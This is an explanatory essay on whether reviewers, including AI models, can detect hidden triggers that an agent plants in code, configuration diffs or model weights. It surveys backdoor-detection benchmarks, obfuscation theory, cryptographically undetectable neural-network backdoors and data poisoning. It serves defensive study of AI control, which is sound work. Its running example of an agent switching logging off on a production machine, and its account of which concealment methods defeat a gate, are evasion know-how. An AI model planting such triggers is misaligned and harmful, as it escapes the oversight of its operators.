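These figures could understate what an AI reviewer would find in a proposal, because compiled programs of that size are much harder to read than a short diff. They could also overstate it, because the tasks may have been easy. In a discussion on Hacker News, one of the benchmark's authors called them entry level, and a commenter said that the authors had not obfuscated anything. The result shows that some models could find some planted backdoors in undisguised code in early 2026, but not how many they would find behind a hash or an encrypted block.

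### Clearing a proposal

Clearing a proposal is the hardest of the three tasks, because the reviewer has to be right about everything the change could do. BinaryAudit tests part of this by giving agents programs without a planted backdoor. Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative* reports that 14 of 15 models passed every run on one clean version of Sozu, a program that distributes network traffic. Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2* reports that 11 of 14 did so on another. Claude Sonnet 4 passed every run on the first and failed every run on the second, so a model's result on a single clean program is weak evidence of its false-alarm rate.

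A model that never reported anything would pass all of these clean tests, so the detection rate matters too. A Hacker News commenter summarised the benchmark's results as 46% detection and 22% false alarms for Claude Opus 4.6, and at most 18% detection with no false alarms for the GPT models. This is a weak source, but the figures help illustrate how far a verdict can be trusted.

Suppose that 1% of proposals contain a hidden trigger and that a reviewer performs like Opus 4.6 in that summary. Out of 10,000 proposals, 100 contain a trigger, and the reviewer flags 46 of them. It also flags 2,178 of the 9,900 clean ones. A flagged proposal therefore has about a 2% chance of containing a trigger, and an unflagged one still has about a 0.7% chance. With a reviewer like the GPT models, a flag would be strong evidence of a trigger, but an unflagged proposal would still have about a 0.8% chance of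 containing one. Repeating the review with the same model may help less than hoped, because it may miss the same triggers each time.

None of the four studies of explanation tests the cases that matter most here, which are hashed comparisons and payloads encrypted under an environment value. Like a solver, a language model cannot reverse a good hash, but it can recognise the call to the hash function and suggest names to try. It is plausible that current models would usually notice such a call in a short diff, but none of the studies measures that.

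None of them use configuration files either. A configuration diff is usually shorter and easier to read than a compiled program, which should make a trigger easier to notice. But the environment check may be an instruction in ordinary English to behave differently on a certain machine. A constraint solver cannot process such an instruction, and no compiler defines its exact meaning. A company could get better evidence by planting harmless triggers, like the logging example, in copies of its old diffs and counting how many its reviewer finds.

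## Does theory prove that hidden triggers cannot be detected?

A better tool or a newer model might avoid the mistakes made by those tested so far, but some theorems apply to every possible tool. The oldest of these show that no procedure can judge every program correctly, though this matters less to a gate than it may seem. Later results from cryptography, which matter more, show that under certain conditions nobody can efficiently tell a harmful hidden payload from a harmless one.

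### No procedure is right about every program

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, concerns questions about what a program does rather than what its text looks like, such as "Does this program switch the log off on some machine?" It states that no procedure can answer such a question correctly for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Some programs switch the log off and others don't, so no procedure always gets this question right.

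Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no perfect virus detector can exist. He supposed that one did, then described a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what it reports. In a logging version of the argument, a program counts as bad if it ever switches the log off. The program switches the log off if the detector reports it as good and leaves the log on if the detector reports it as bad, so the detector is wrong in both cases.

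```
if detector(this program) is "good":
    logging_level = "off"
otherwise:
    logging_level = "debug"
```

The program switches the log off if the detector returns "good", which makes the program bad, and keeps a full log if it returns "bad", which makes the program good. The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect one cannot exist. Cohen used the same argument to show that no procedure can always tell whether two programs do the same thing. A gate therefore cannot rely on a general tool to confirm that a rewritten script behaves like the old one. Cohen later published such limits, together with experiments and possible defences, in *Computer Viruses* (1987).

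These proofs rule out a detector that always answers and is never wrong in either direction. A gate can work with less, by accepting only proposals that its analysis has shown to be safe and rejecting all others, including those on which the analysis runs out of time. If the analysis never labels a bad program safe, the gate never accepts one. However, the gate also rejects some good programs, and Cohen's contradictory program can be one of them. If the detector returns "undecided" for that program, the gate rejects it, even though the program would have kept a full log and done no harm.

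Cohen himself was willing to flag many harmless programs to catch a large number of viruses, though he expected to miss some. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise treats the impossibility results as a reason to redefine the problem and look for methods that work well in practice.

Undecidability also depends on programs being able to run for any length of time. If a program reads 64 bits and always stops within a second, a reviewer could in principle run it on every possible input and see everything it does. At one second per input, this would take one machine about 585 billion years. The useful question for a gate is therefore what a reviewer can find out in a reasonable time, which cryptographers have studied closely.

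### An ideal obfuscator, and a proof that it cannot exist

Testing will not find a trigger that fires only on a random 128-bit value, so the reviewer can only hope to find it by inspecting the code.

An obfuscator is an algorithm that rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its text reveals less. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, which first appeared in 2001, defined an ideal version called a virtual black-box obfuscator. It turns a program C into a program O(C) that computes the same function and is not enormously larger. The security condition compares a reader with a tester. The reader, A, has the full text of O(C) and answers some yes-or-no question about the program. The tester, S, knows only the size of C and can run it on inputs of its choice. For every efficient reader there must be an efficient tester such that

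|Pr[A answers yes] − Pr[S answers yes]| ≤ α

Here α is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of the program's size. In other words, reading the obfuscated program is no more useful than running it.

Even ideal, virtual black-box obfuscation would threaten a gate only when the trigger is so rare that testing misses it. If a payload runs under every host name except test-07, for example, a tester will see it on the first run under another name.

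Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet this standard for all programs. Their proof starts with two programs, C and D, that share two secret random strings, *a* and *b*. C returns *b* if its input is *a*, and all zeros otherwise. D takes the text of another program, runs that program on *a*, and returns 1 if the result is *b*.

A reader who has the texts of both programs can give the text of C to D and get the answer 1. This works however heavily the texts are obfuscated, because obfuscation doesn't change what the programs do. A tester who can only run C and D has no text of C to give to D. Unless the tester guesses a, C looks exactly like a program that always returns zeros. The reader can tell those two programs apart, because D returns 0 when given the one that always returns zeros (unless b is also all zeros).

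Barak and colleagues combined C and D into one program, with a switch that selects between them. They needed a further step for circuits, which are programs with inputs of a fixed length, because the obfuscated text of C may be too long for D to take as input. There, the reader works through C one gate at a time with the help of D, which handles the secret values in encrypted form. They also proved a stronger result, again for specially built programs. A reader can reconstruct the complete original source code from any program that does the same thing as the original, while a tester cannot learn even one particular bit of it.

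### Why the proof gives a reviewer little comfort

The theorem shows that every obfuscator fails on some programs, which does not mean that a clever enough reader can see through every obfuscated program. Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived. An author who wants to hide a trigger only needs an obfuscator that works on the one program containing it.

The counterexample contains a trigger in the program C, which checks for the value a and has b as its payload. A second program, D, exposes C because it holds the same secrets and is designed to test other programs for them. If a proposal contained only an obfuscated C, the reader would have no such program to test it with.

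Barak and colleagues left open whether obfuscators could exist for restricted kinds of program, such as point functions. A point function returns 1 for exactly one input and 0 for every other, like the test "is the host name prod-01?". Ran Canetti had already laid the basis for hiding such functions in 1997, with work on hash functions that reveal no partial information about their input. An ordinary one-way function may reveal partial information, as Futoransky and colleagues warned.

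In 2004 Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai proved that a program can hide a point function by storing a hash of the right value, if the hash function behaves like a truly random one. Their proof also covers programs that release a message when given the right input. In 2005 Wee replaced the idealised hash function with the assumption that certain functions are exceptionally hard to invert. Di Crescenzo, Bahler and colleagues later turned such constructions into working software in *Practical Implementations of Program Obfuscators for Point Functions*. They describe point-function obfuscators as the first obfuscators with security proofs based on common cryptographic assumptions.

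The hashed check in the logging example is related to these constructions but simpler. However, a point function compares the input itself with a fixed value, so a reviewer can still see which input the check uses.

### Compute-and-compare programs

In 2017 two groups independently found a way to hide much more. Wichs and Zirdelis (2017), in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, named the programs that their method covers. A compute-and-compare program applies a function f to its input x and compares the result with a target y:

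CC[f, y](x) = 1 if f(x) = y, and 0 otherwise.

A second version carries a message z and releases it only if f(x) = y. Goyal, Koppula and Waters describe practically the same thing in *Lockable Obfuscation* and call y the lock value. In the logging example, the symbols have these meanings.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the logging example |
|---|---|---|
| x | What the program receives from its environment | The host name, the user name and the date |
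| f | What the program does with x before comparing | Picks out the host name |
| y | The value that it looks for | "prod-01" |
| z | The payload | The line that sets the level to "warning" |

A point function is the special case in which f returns its input unchanged. The advance is allowing f to be any efficient calculation, which the obfuscated program hides along with y and z. As with the subsequence trigger of Futoransky and colleagues, the reviewer sees that the program reads three facts but cannot tell which of them matter.

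### How the construction works

The security of both constructions depends on a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. Suppose that somebody has chosen two secret numbers, s₁ and s₂, and publishes equations such as

3s₁ + 5s₂ ≈ 14 (mod 17)

where "mod 17" means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. If the equations were exact, two of them would normally be enough to find both numbers. But each published answer may be off by a small random error, and the usual method of combining equations also combines the errors until they swamp the answer. With two unknowns, anyone can still try all the possibilities. With hundreds, nobody knows an efficient method, and the equations look like random numbers.

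The 2025 lecture notes *Compute-and-Compare Obfuscation*, by Srinivasan and Liu, give a simplified version of the Wichs and Zirdelis construction. The construction represents f as a route through a grid of points. One bit of the input decides the route's direction at each step, and its end point gives one bit of the output. The author assigns a large matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, to every point. Each step also gets two matrices, one for bit 0 and one for bit 1.

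To run the program, a computer multiplies the matrices that match its input. The product is approximately a random secret multiplied by the matrix of the point where the route ended, so it resembles an LWE equation and looks random. The computer does this once for each bit of f's output and adds up the results. The author chooses the end-point matrices so that those spelling out y add up to zero. If f(x) equals y, everything cancels except the small errors, so the total consists of small numbers. Otherwise, the total is large and looks random.

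The security proof replaces the parts of this program with random numbers step by step, starting with the end points. If y is unpredictable, nobody can tell that some of those matrices add up to zero, because too many combinations might be the special one. The proof then works backwards through the steps of the route, and nobody can detect each replacement if LWE is hard. The end result contains no information about f or y.

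### What this means for a detector

The random-looking replacement is called a simulation. In the definition by Goyal and colleagues, the simulator that produces it receives only a security setting and the sizes of the program and the message. If the lock value is random and secret, no efficient method can distinguish the simulator's output from a real obfuscated program.

This follows from the black-box idea. Compute-and-compare programs with an unpredictable y are evasive, meaning that any input chosen in advance will almost certainly produce 0. Srinivasan and Liu point out that a simulator does not need to run such a program, because it can answer 0 to every test. A reviewer learns no more from reading the program than from testing it, and learns practically nothing from testing.

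The consequence for a gate takes only a few lines to derive. Take any efficient detector, such as a solver, a learned classifier or a language model, and have it flag the programs it considers harmful. Let p₁ be the chance that it flags an obfuscated program with a harmful payload, for instance one that switches the log off. Let p₂ be the chance that it flags one of the same size with a harmless payload, and p₀ the chance that it flags the simulator's output for that size. Since the detector cannot tell either program from the simulation,

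|p₁ − p₀| ≤ ε and |p₂ − p₀| ≤ ε

where ε is negligible. The difference between p₁ and p₂ cannot exceed the sum of these two gaps, so

|p₁ − p₂| ≤ 2ε

If ε were one in a billion, a reviewer that flagged 46% of the harmful programs would also flag 46% of the harmless ones, to within two parts in a billion. A flag would then carry almost no information. If 1% of such proposals were harmful, about 1% of the flagged ones would be too.

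The same derivation applies to two different functions f of equal size, so the detector cannot tell a program that looks for a production machine from one that looks for a test machine. It also cannot tell either one from a simulated program that contains no payload. The payload's length can still reveal something, but padding a short text with spaces can make it as long as a longer one.

Greater skill or a bigger model does not help, because the result covers every method that runs in a reasonable time. This limit is much stronger than those found in the studies of language models, which tested particular models on particular programs.

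### When the theorem does not apply

The result assumes that LWE is hard to solve, which nobody has proved. But researchers have studied the problem intensively for about twenty years, and much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers depends on it or close variants. Goyal and colleagues need only the ordinary assumption about how long an attack would take, although their construction uses unusually large numbers in the LWE equations. A reviewer would still be unwise to count on somebody breaking LWE.

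A negligible ε becomes tiny as the security setting grows, but the theorem alone does not guarantee a particular value for a program of a given size. An author who used small matrices to keep the program short might therefore get little protection.

The other condition is much more promising for a gate. The target y must be unpredictable, even to somebody who knows f and z. Wichs and Zirdelis also require y to be unpredictable given anything else the reader may know, which they call auxiliary input. They allow any y that is hard enough to guess, while Goyal and colleagues assume a completely random y.

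A company's list of its machines is auxiliary input. If y is one of 5,000 host names on the list, its min-entropy is at most about 12 bits, and the theorem gives no protection against a reviewer who has the list. The reviewer can run the obfuscated program on each machine's details and see whether it releases a message, just as candidate values were tested against a hash earlier. Wichs and Zirdelis say that their method gives no meaningful security against people who know enough about y. Those people are the intended users, since the program never does anything for everyone else.

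But hiding f can make the reviewer's list longer. Suppose x contains the host name and the time to the nearest second. If the program used an ordinary hashed check of the host name alone, the reviewer could see that it ignored the time and would need only 5,000 tests. When f is hidden, the reviewer cannot rule out that the time matters. Covering the coming year on 5,000 machines takes about 1.6 × 10¹¹ runs, or 5,000 years on a computer that manages one run a second. If the program instead checked a hash of the host name and time together, trying every combination would take about 16 seconds at the rate assumed earlier.

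The condition on y also excludes the negative tests and date ranges that do not fit environment-derived keys. For the test "the host name is not test-07", f would return yes or no and y would be "yes", which anyone can guess. Making y a long secret string that f returns whenever the test succeeds would not meet the condition either, because f would then contain y, and someone who knew f could predict it.

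Wichs and Zirdelis also mention a 2014 proof that no black-box obfuscator can work for all evasive (rarely activated) programs if the reader may have auxiliary input. They identified a large group of evasive programs that can be obfuscated this way. It may or may not be possible to hide an evasive program outside that group.

The theorem applies most fully to trigger values that cannot be guessed, such as a random message that somebody will send next month. If the program is well constructed, a better method of reading it will not substitute for knowing the value.

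### What the obfuscated program cannot hide

The obfuscation in these proofs hides what a program does, but not the fact that it is obfuscated. The obfuscated programs consist of large matrices and a routine that multiplies them. A reviewer who found one in a change to a logging level would know something was wrong without understanding the matrices. Such a program might be much harder to notice in a file of model weights, which already consists of unexplained numbers.

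As with a hashed check, a reader can also still see where the value comes from. A compute-and-compare program only calculates and cannot read the host name from the operating system, so ordinary code around it has to collect x, pass it in and apply any message the program outputs.

So a detector can still usually tell whether a proposal contains something unreadable, but the theorem makes it infeasible to tell whether the unreadable part is harmful.

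### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which their impossibility result does not rule out. It requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, "n × 2" and "n + n" always give the same output. If they were padded to the same size and one of them was obfuscated, a reader could not efficiently tell which one it was.

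The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) does not directly cover a pair of programs where one has a harmful payload and the other a harmless one, because the two behave differently on the target machine. iO still matters for a gate, because Barak and colleagues showed that efficient iO is essentially as good as any other obfuscator, and their argument applies to hidden triggers.

A specialised obfuscator of the 2017 kind can turn a plain compute-and-compare program into a protected version, and the plain program can be padded to the same size. The two programs then do the same thing and are equally large, so nobody can tell them apart after iO is applied to each. Applying iO to the protected version cannot reveal anything new about it, because anyone who has that version could apply iO themselves. Applying iO directly to the padded plain program therefore hides the trigger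 about as well as the specialised method does, under the same conditions on y.

According to *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025), a sufficiently strong form of iO, together with a standard kind of one-way function, is enough to hide point functions.

An author with practical indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would not need a specialised construction for each kind of trigger, because iO would apply to any program. It would hide whatever any efficient obfuscator of comparable output size could hide. But it could not hide a payload that ordinary tests activate, because the obfuscated program must behave like the original.

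### How close iO is to practical use

An inefficient form of iO searches through all programs of the same size as the original, in alphabetical order, and outputs the first one that does the same thing. It therefore turns any two equivalent programs of equal size into exactly the same program, but the search takes too long to be practical for anything except tiny programs.

Garg and colleagues proposed the first efficient candidate for general programs in 2013, though "efficient" still allowed obfuscated programs to be very large. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reports that in one line of early constructions, the size of the obfuscated program grew roughly as s¹¹, where s is the size of the original, until researchers reduced this to s⁵. At s⁵, doubling the size of a program makes its obfuscated version 32 times as large.

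In 2017 Wichs and Zirdelis wrote that nobody had much confidence in the security of the existing candidates for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). In 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai built iO from assumptions that most cryptographers find reasonable. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, called the result exciting in theory but "not even remotely close to being practical", and said that simple calculations take several days.

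The 2020 construction relies partly on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break, so researchers have looked for versions based on lattices, the area of mathematics that LWE belongs to. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) warn that all current lattice-based candidates need new, non-standard assumptions, many of which other researchers have already broken. The compute-and-compare results are much better supported because they need only LWE.

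Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, is among the most active practical efforts and hopes to use iO for private transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Earlier methods built iO from functional encryption, in which a key reveals only the result of a chosen calculation on the encrypted data, and had to repeat a slow encryption step for every bit of input. In *Diamond iO*, which presents the team's main design, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replace this step with simple matrix products and estimate that it becomes at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster.

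This enormous figure is a poor guide to the total running time, because the improved step now takes less than 10⁻³¹ % of the estimated time needed to run the obfuscated program. Decryption in the underlying scheme takes nearly all the rest. The design also needs two assumptions beyond LWE, one of them new. Suegami and colleagues still describe iO as "far from practical" in their June 2026 revision.

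Measurements from the project support that description. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, the notes to a podcast interview with two of the team, reports that obfuscating a circuit with 4 bits of input can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Four bits are too few to encode one letter of a host name, and they allow only 16 possible inputs, so a reviewer could run the program on all of them and record everything it does.

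The project's next goal would be more relevant to a gate. In *Machina iO*, PSE, the foundation's privacy research group, planned to obfuscate programs with at least 64 bits of input in the third quarter of 2026. Such a program could read a short host name like "prod-01", which takes 56 bits in ordinary text encoding, and nobody could run it on all 2⁶⁴ inputs. In another version of the roadmap, PSE would also accept an estimate of hardware costs and performance instead of a demonstration.

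The team does not appear to have publicly announced reaching 64 bits. The latest post about iO listed by PSE, from May 2026, is about decryption keys for a different form of encryption. In *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, Suegami and Bottazzi (2025) describe the remaining pieces as technically concrete, but only if their security assumptions hold up.

A second group, Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025), believes it has already given the first practical demonstration of iO, with help from hardware. In *HardCODE*, a preprint, they obfuscated a standard test circuit called C-17 with little overhead. C-17 has six logic gates and five inputs, so its complete behaviour fits in a table of 32 rows. More importantly, the method needs a tamper-proof device that stores a secret key. Software-only iO has to stay secure against a reader who holds the entire program, whereas here the reader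 never sees the key. An agent that can propose only changes to text and files could not use the method unless the company already had such a device connected and let the agent's programs use it.

A gate in late 2026 is therefore very unlikely to receive a proposal protected by general-purpose iO, and a 50-gigabyte file would be easy to notice. Hashed checks and payloads encrypted under an environment value are a more immediate concern because any computer can run them in a fraction of a second.

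## Can such a trigger be hidden in model weights?

A configuration diff can include a new checkpoint, which is a complete set of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), or a fine-tuned adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that adjusts an existing model. A reviewer can open either file but will find little they can interpret, because no single number has a meaning of its own. Even a small adapter may hold 65,536 numbers for each table of weights it adjusts, and a large model has hundreds of these tables.

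Researchers call a trigger in a model's weights a backdoor. In the logging example, a backdoored model might recommend the "warning" level whenever "prod-01" appears in its input, perhaps in the output of a command, and "debug" otherwise. Unlike a script, a model gets information about the machine only through its input, so a tester on test-07 can type in "prod-01" and see what the model recommends. Trying 5,000 host names takes 5,000 runs, or several times as many if the behaviour also depends on the surrounding text.

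This does not help if the backdoor is triggered only by an input that nobody can predict. The reviewer would then have to find the backdoor in the weights. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that nobody can do this efficiently for some kinds of model. Most of their results concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Whoever plants the backdoor must also alter an input later to activate it, so an agent would need an accomplice, or a later run of its own, to supply that input.

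### Hidden from anyone who can only run the model

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank can test the model on past applications, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it make any application succeed by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

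A backdoor is black-box undetectable if someone who can only run the model cannot efficiently tell it from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if this is true even for someone who has all the weights and the training data.

Their black-box construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce. The trainer adds a routine that runs alongside the original model and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The routine replaces the model's answer if the signature is valid and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

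This works for any classifier if one-way functions exist, which nearly all cryptography assumes. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the original and altered models differ, so ordinary tests give the same results for both. Seeing several altered inputs does not help anyone make a new one.

A reviewer who has the weights still cannot find an input that activates the backdoor. They may be able to find the routine that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. They would then be in much the same position as someone who finds a hashed check in a script. The routine might be hard to notice in a large model, because a network of about four layers can check signatures for some schemes.

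Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rewrite any network so that ordinary further training does not change it at all. The rewritten network is similar in size and has one more layer. A gate therefore cannot rely on a little extra training to remove a backdoor, although a network that never changes in training would look suspicious.

### Hidden from someone who has every weight

The white-box construction applies to a much simpler kind of model, a network trained on random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer and computes

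h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers. The product gᵢ·x multiplies each number in the list by the matching number in the input x and adds up the results. The offsets bᵢ are also random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The sign of the weighted total determines which of two answers the model gives, such as "approve" or "reject".

A dishonest trainer draws the lists gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret key k. The lists look like ordinary random numbers, but gᵢ·k is nearly always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is about 0.81. If gᵢ·k is 3.5, adding k raises the value to 3.6, and the cosine becomes about −0.81. When every term changes sign, the total does too, which changes "reject"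 to "approve".

To notice anything wrong with the lists, a reviewer would have to solve a version of learning with errors that uses continuous numbers, which earlier work had shown to be as hard as certain lattice problems. If those problems are hard, no efficient detector can do noticeably better than guessing. The trainer can even run the agreed program on the agreed data, because the trainer tampers only with the random numbers.

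The result may not apply to an agent's language model. Training a language model adjusts all of its layers over many steps, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the starting numbers could survive that. They describe the construction as a proof of concept. Anyone who sees an input before and after the alteration can also recover the key, k, by subtracting one from the other.

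Later research casts doubt on how much advantage the key gives. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the key. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, provide some experimental support. They built the backdoor with ordinary Python libraries in a network with 64 inputs and 1,200 random features. The real key changed 86.9% of the model's predictions, and over 99% under other settings, but a random false key changed 48.9%. Someone without the key could therefore probably change a particular prediction by trying a few false keys.

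The backdoored model was as accurate as a clean one (68.8% against 68.4%), and none of six standard statistical tests found a significant difference between them. This is good evidence that the construction works and needs no special tools, but weak evidence that nobody could detect the backdoor, because Collins and colleagues did not try an attack designed to expose it. They warn that the hardness proofs may be meaningless for networks as small as theirs, which had at most 128 inputs.

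### Larger networks

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, describe a way to hide a backdoor in neural networks in general. Their method converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, adds the backdoor, applies indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and converts the result back into a network. They proved that if iO and one-way functions exist, nobody can efficiently tell whether the finished network contains a backdoor, even with full access to its weights.

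However, the proof compares the backdoored network with an honest one obfuscated in the same way. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies might obfuscate their models anyway, to protect trade secrets or private training data. If the honest proposals a gate reviews never contain obfuscated networks, an obfuscated one stands out. Extending the result to language models also requires assuming a method for hiding messages in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and iO is still far from practical.

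In the same year, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues published *Unelicitable backdoors via cryptographic transformer circuits*, which builds a backdoor without iO by writing cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), nobody can efficiently find an input that activates such a backdoor, even with all of the weights, but the construction does not fully hide the backdoor's presence. A reviewer might therefore find the backdoor without learning which input activates it.

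In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) took normally trained image classifiers and changed only the last few layers, adding random noise and a weak signal in a secret direction to some of the weights. An altered image carries a matching signal, which passes through the layers and raises the score of the chosen category.

Finding the secret direction is an instance of sparse PCA. The task is to decide whether many lists of random numbers vary slightly more than expected along one hidden direction that involves only a few positions. If sparse PCA is as hard as most researchers believe, no efficient detector can reliably tell the backdoored classifier from one with only the noise added. The detector's advantage over guessing shrinks as the layers get wider, but nobody knows how fast, so we can't use the theorem to calculate that advantage for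 a particular model.

The theorem compares the backdoored model with a noise-only classifier, so it does not show that the backdoored model is hard to tell from the untouched original. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the noise hardly changes the classifier's answers, and a sound detector should therefore call the noise-only version clean. That is reasonable for someone who downloads a model and has nothing to compare it with. A gate's reviewer, however, usually has the previous weights and can subtract them from the proposed ones and ask why somebody added noise to certain columns.

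The researchers tested three kinds of classifier on pictures of objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The table shows the percentage of altered images that the classifiers put in the chosen category and, in brackets, the loss of ordinary accuracy in percentage points.

| Images | ConvNet | ResNet-18 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% (6.1) | 93.5% (8.5) | 99.6% (0.2) |
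| SVHN | 75.5% (5.9) | 80.4% (9.1) | 95.5% (1.4) |
| GTSRB | 75.0% (7.9) | 60.8% (7.0) | 70.8% (0.4) |

Three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. An ordinary accuracy test is simpler and would have done better on some of these models. It should detect a loss of eight or nine points, though probably not the 0.2-point loss for ViT-Small on CIFAR-10.

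Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result that holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a table A of random numbers that training never changes, and it must reduce n input numbers to m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. The later layers, written g, must not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

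The trainer chooses A so that a secret list z, made up of the numbers 1 and −1, gives almost zero when multiplied by A. Adding z to an input then barely changes the output:

g(A(x + z)) = g(Ax + Az) ≈ g(Ax)

The holder of z can therefore alter any input in a way that barely changes the model's output. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. This power is narrower than choosing the model's answer, but it could help the holder evade a model that screens inputs.

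The chance of detecting the tampering is at most about √(m/n), up to factors left unspecified in the theorem. Bogdanov and colleagues tried the idea on small pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. The square root is then 0.57, so the bound is probably weak for that network, and they leave a precise estimate to later work. A simple classifier using the network's output was about 89% accurate, which shows that such a network can learn something useful. But they could not use an ordinary classifier as the whole network, because its last layers narrow to a few categories, which breaks the second condition.

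### A game in which the defender sees the input

A reviewer who cannot find a backdoor in the weights may still catch it when somebody uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker knows the defender's method, and both work within a fixed class of functions that output yes or no.

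1. The attacker chooses a function f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, an input x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, and on at most a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which it is.

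The defender gets a complete description of the function and can see its outputs on as many random inputs as it has time for. It is also given an input to judge, because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that judging a function without one can be impossible.

The random choice in step 2 gives the defender a chance. Suppose that each function in the class returns yes for exactly one input. If the attacker could pick both functions after seeing x*, it could make the original return yes for x* and the backdoored one return yes for some other random input. In either case, the defender would see a function that returns yes for one random input, along with another random input for which it returns no.

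With unlimited computing power, the best defender wins with a probability of about

1 − (a constant × d × ε)

or one half if that is larger. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. A class with a small d is not flexible enough to hide a rare exception well.

The defender wins by learning a new function from the given function's outputs on random inputs, then running it on the suspicious input. If the backdoor changes at most one output in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of containing a changed one. Most functions learned this way therefore predict the original output, which differs from the backdoored function's output on the trigger. The defender repeats the process with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

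Some classes of functions take far too long to learn. A class is efficiently learnable if a fast algorithm can produce a close copy of any of its functions from examples. The defender can use that algorithm, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Some classes, such as decision trees, allow an even faster defence when all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of questions about the input, and a rare exception needs a long series. The defender therefore only has to check whether the given input led to an unusually long one.

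If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, the class of all circuits of reasonable size is not efficiently defendable. In the proof, the attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, a program that uses a secret key to produce yes-or-no answers that look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. The attacker obfuscates this program with iO and uses the result as f. Once it knows x*, it prepares a restricted key that can compute every answer except the one for x*. It then writes a second program containing the restricted key and the opposite of the correct answer for x*, and obfuscates that program to get f*.

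If the stored answer were correct, f* would behave exactly like f, and iO would make the two indistinguishable. The restricted key also reveals nothing about the answer for x*, so a defender trying to tell whether the stored answer is correct or reversed can do hardly better than guess.

This rules out an efficient defence that works for every circuit, and Kalavasis and colleagues show that any such circuit can be turned into a neural network. But the attacker in the proof also chose the original function, one whose answers look random. A model that does useful work may be much easier to defend. Nobody has shown whether an efficient defence exists for language models produced by ordinary training.

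### What poisoned training data cannot hide

The cryptographic constructions all require somebody to write the weights, choose the random numbers or pick the function directly, but an agent might only be able to propose examples for fine-tuning. Training data prepared to plant a backdoor is called poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a backdoor that enters the model only through the labels, the answers attached to the training inputs.

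Let V be the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. In the logging example, the attacker would label the inputs that satisfy V with "warning" and the rest with "debug", then train the model. If the attack works, the model responds correctly to new inputs as well, which means that the training has turned a set of labelled examples into a working copy of V. That is what it means to learn V. In symbols, the learned rule is

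h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where S is the set of labelled examples and B reports whether the trained model shows the payload on input x. If the backdoor errs on a fraction ε₁ of triggers and ε₀ of other inputs, h is wrong on no more than the larger of the two.

A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good copy of V. If no efficient method can learn V from examples, then efficient training on examples cannot install V in the model, which at best memorises them. Basing V on a secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, a defender can read it. If it is not, the key can affect the model only through the labels, so the same argument applies.

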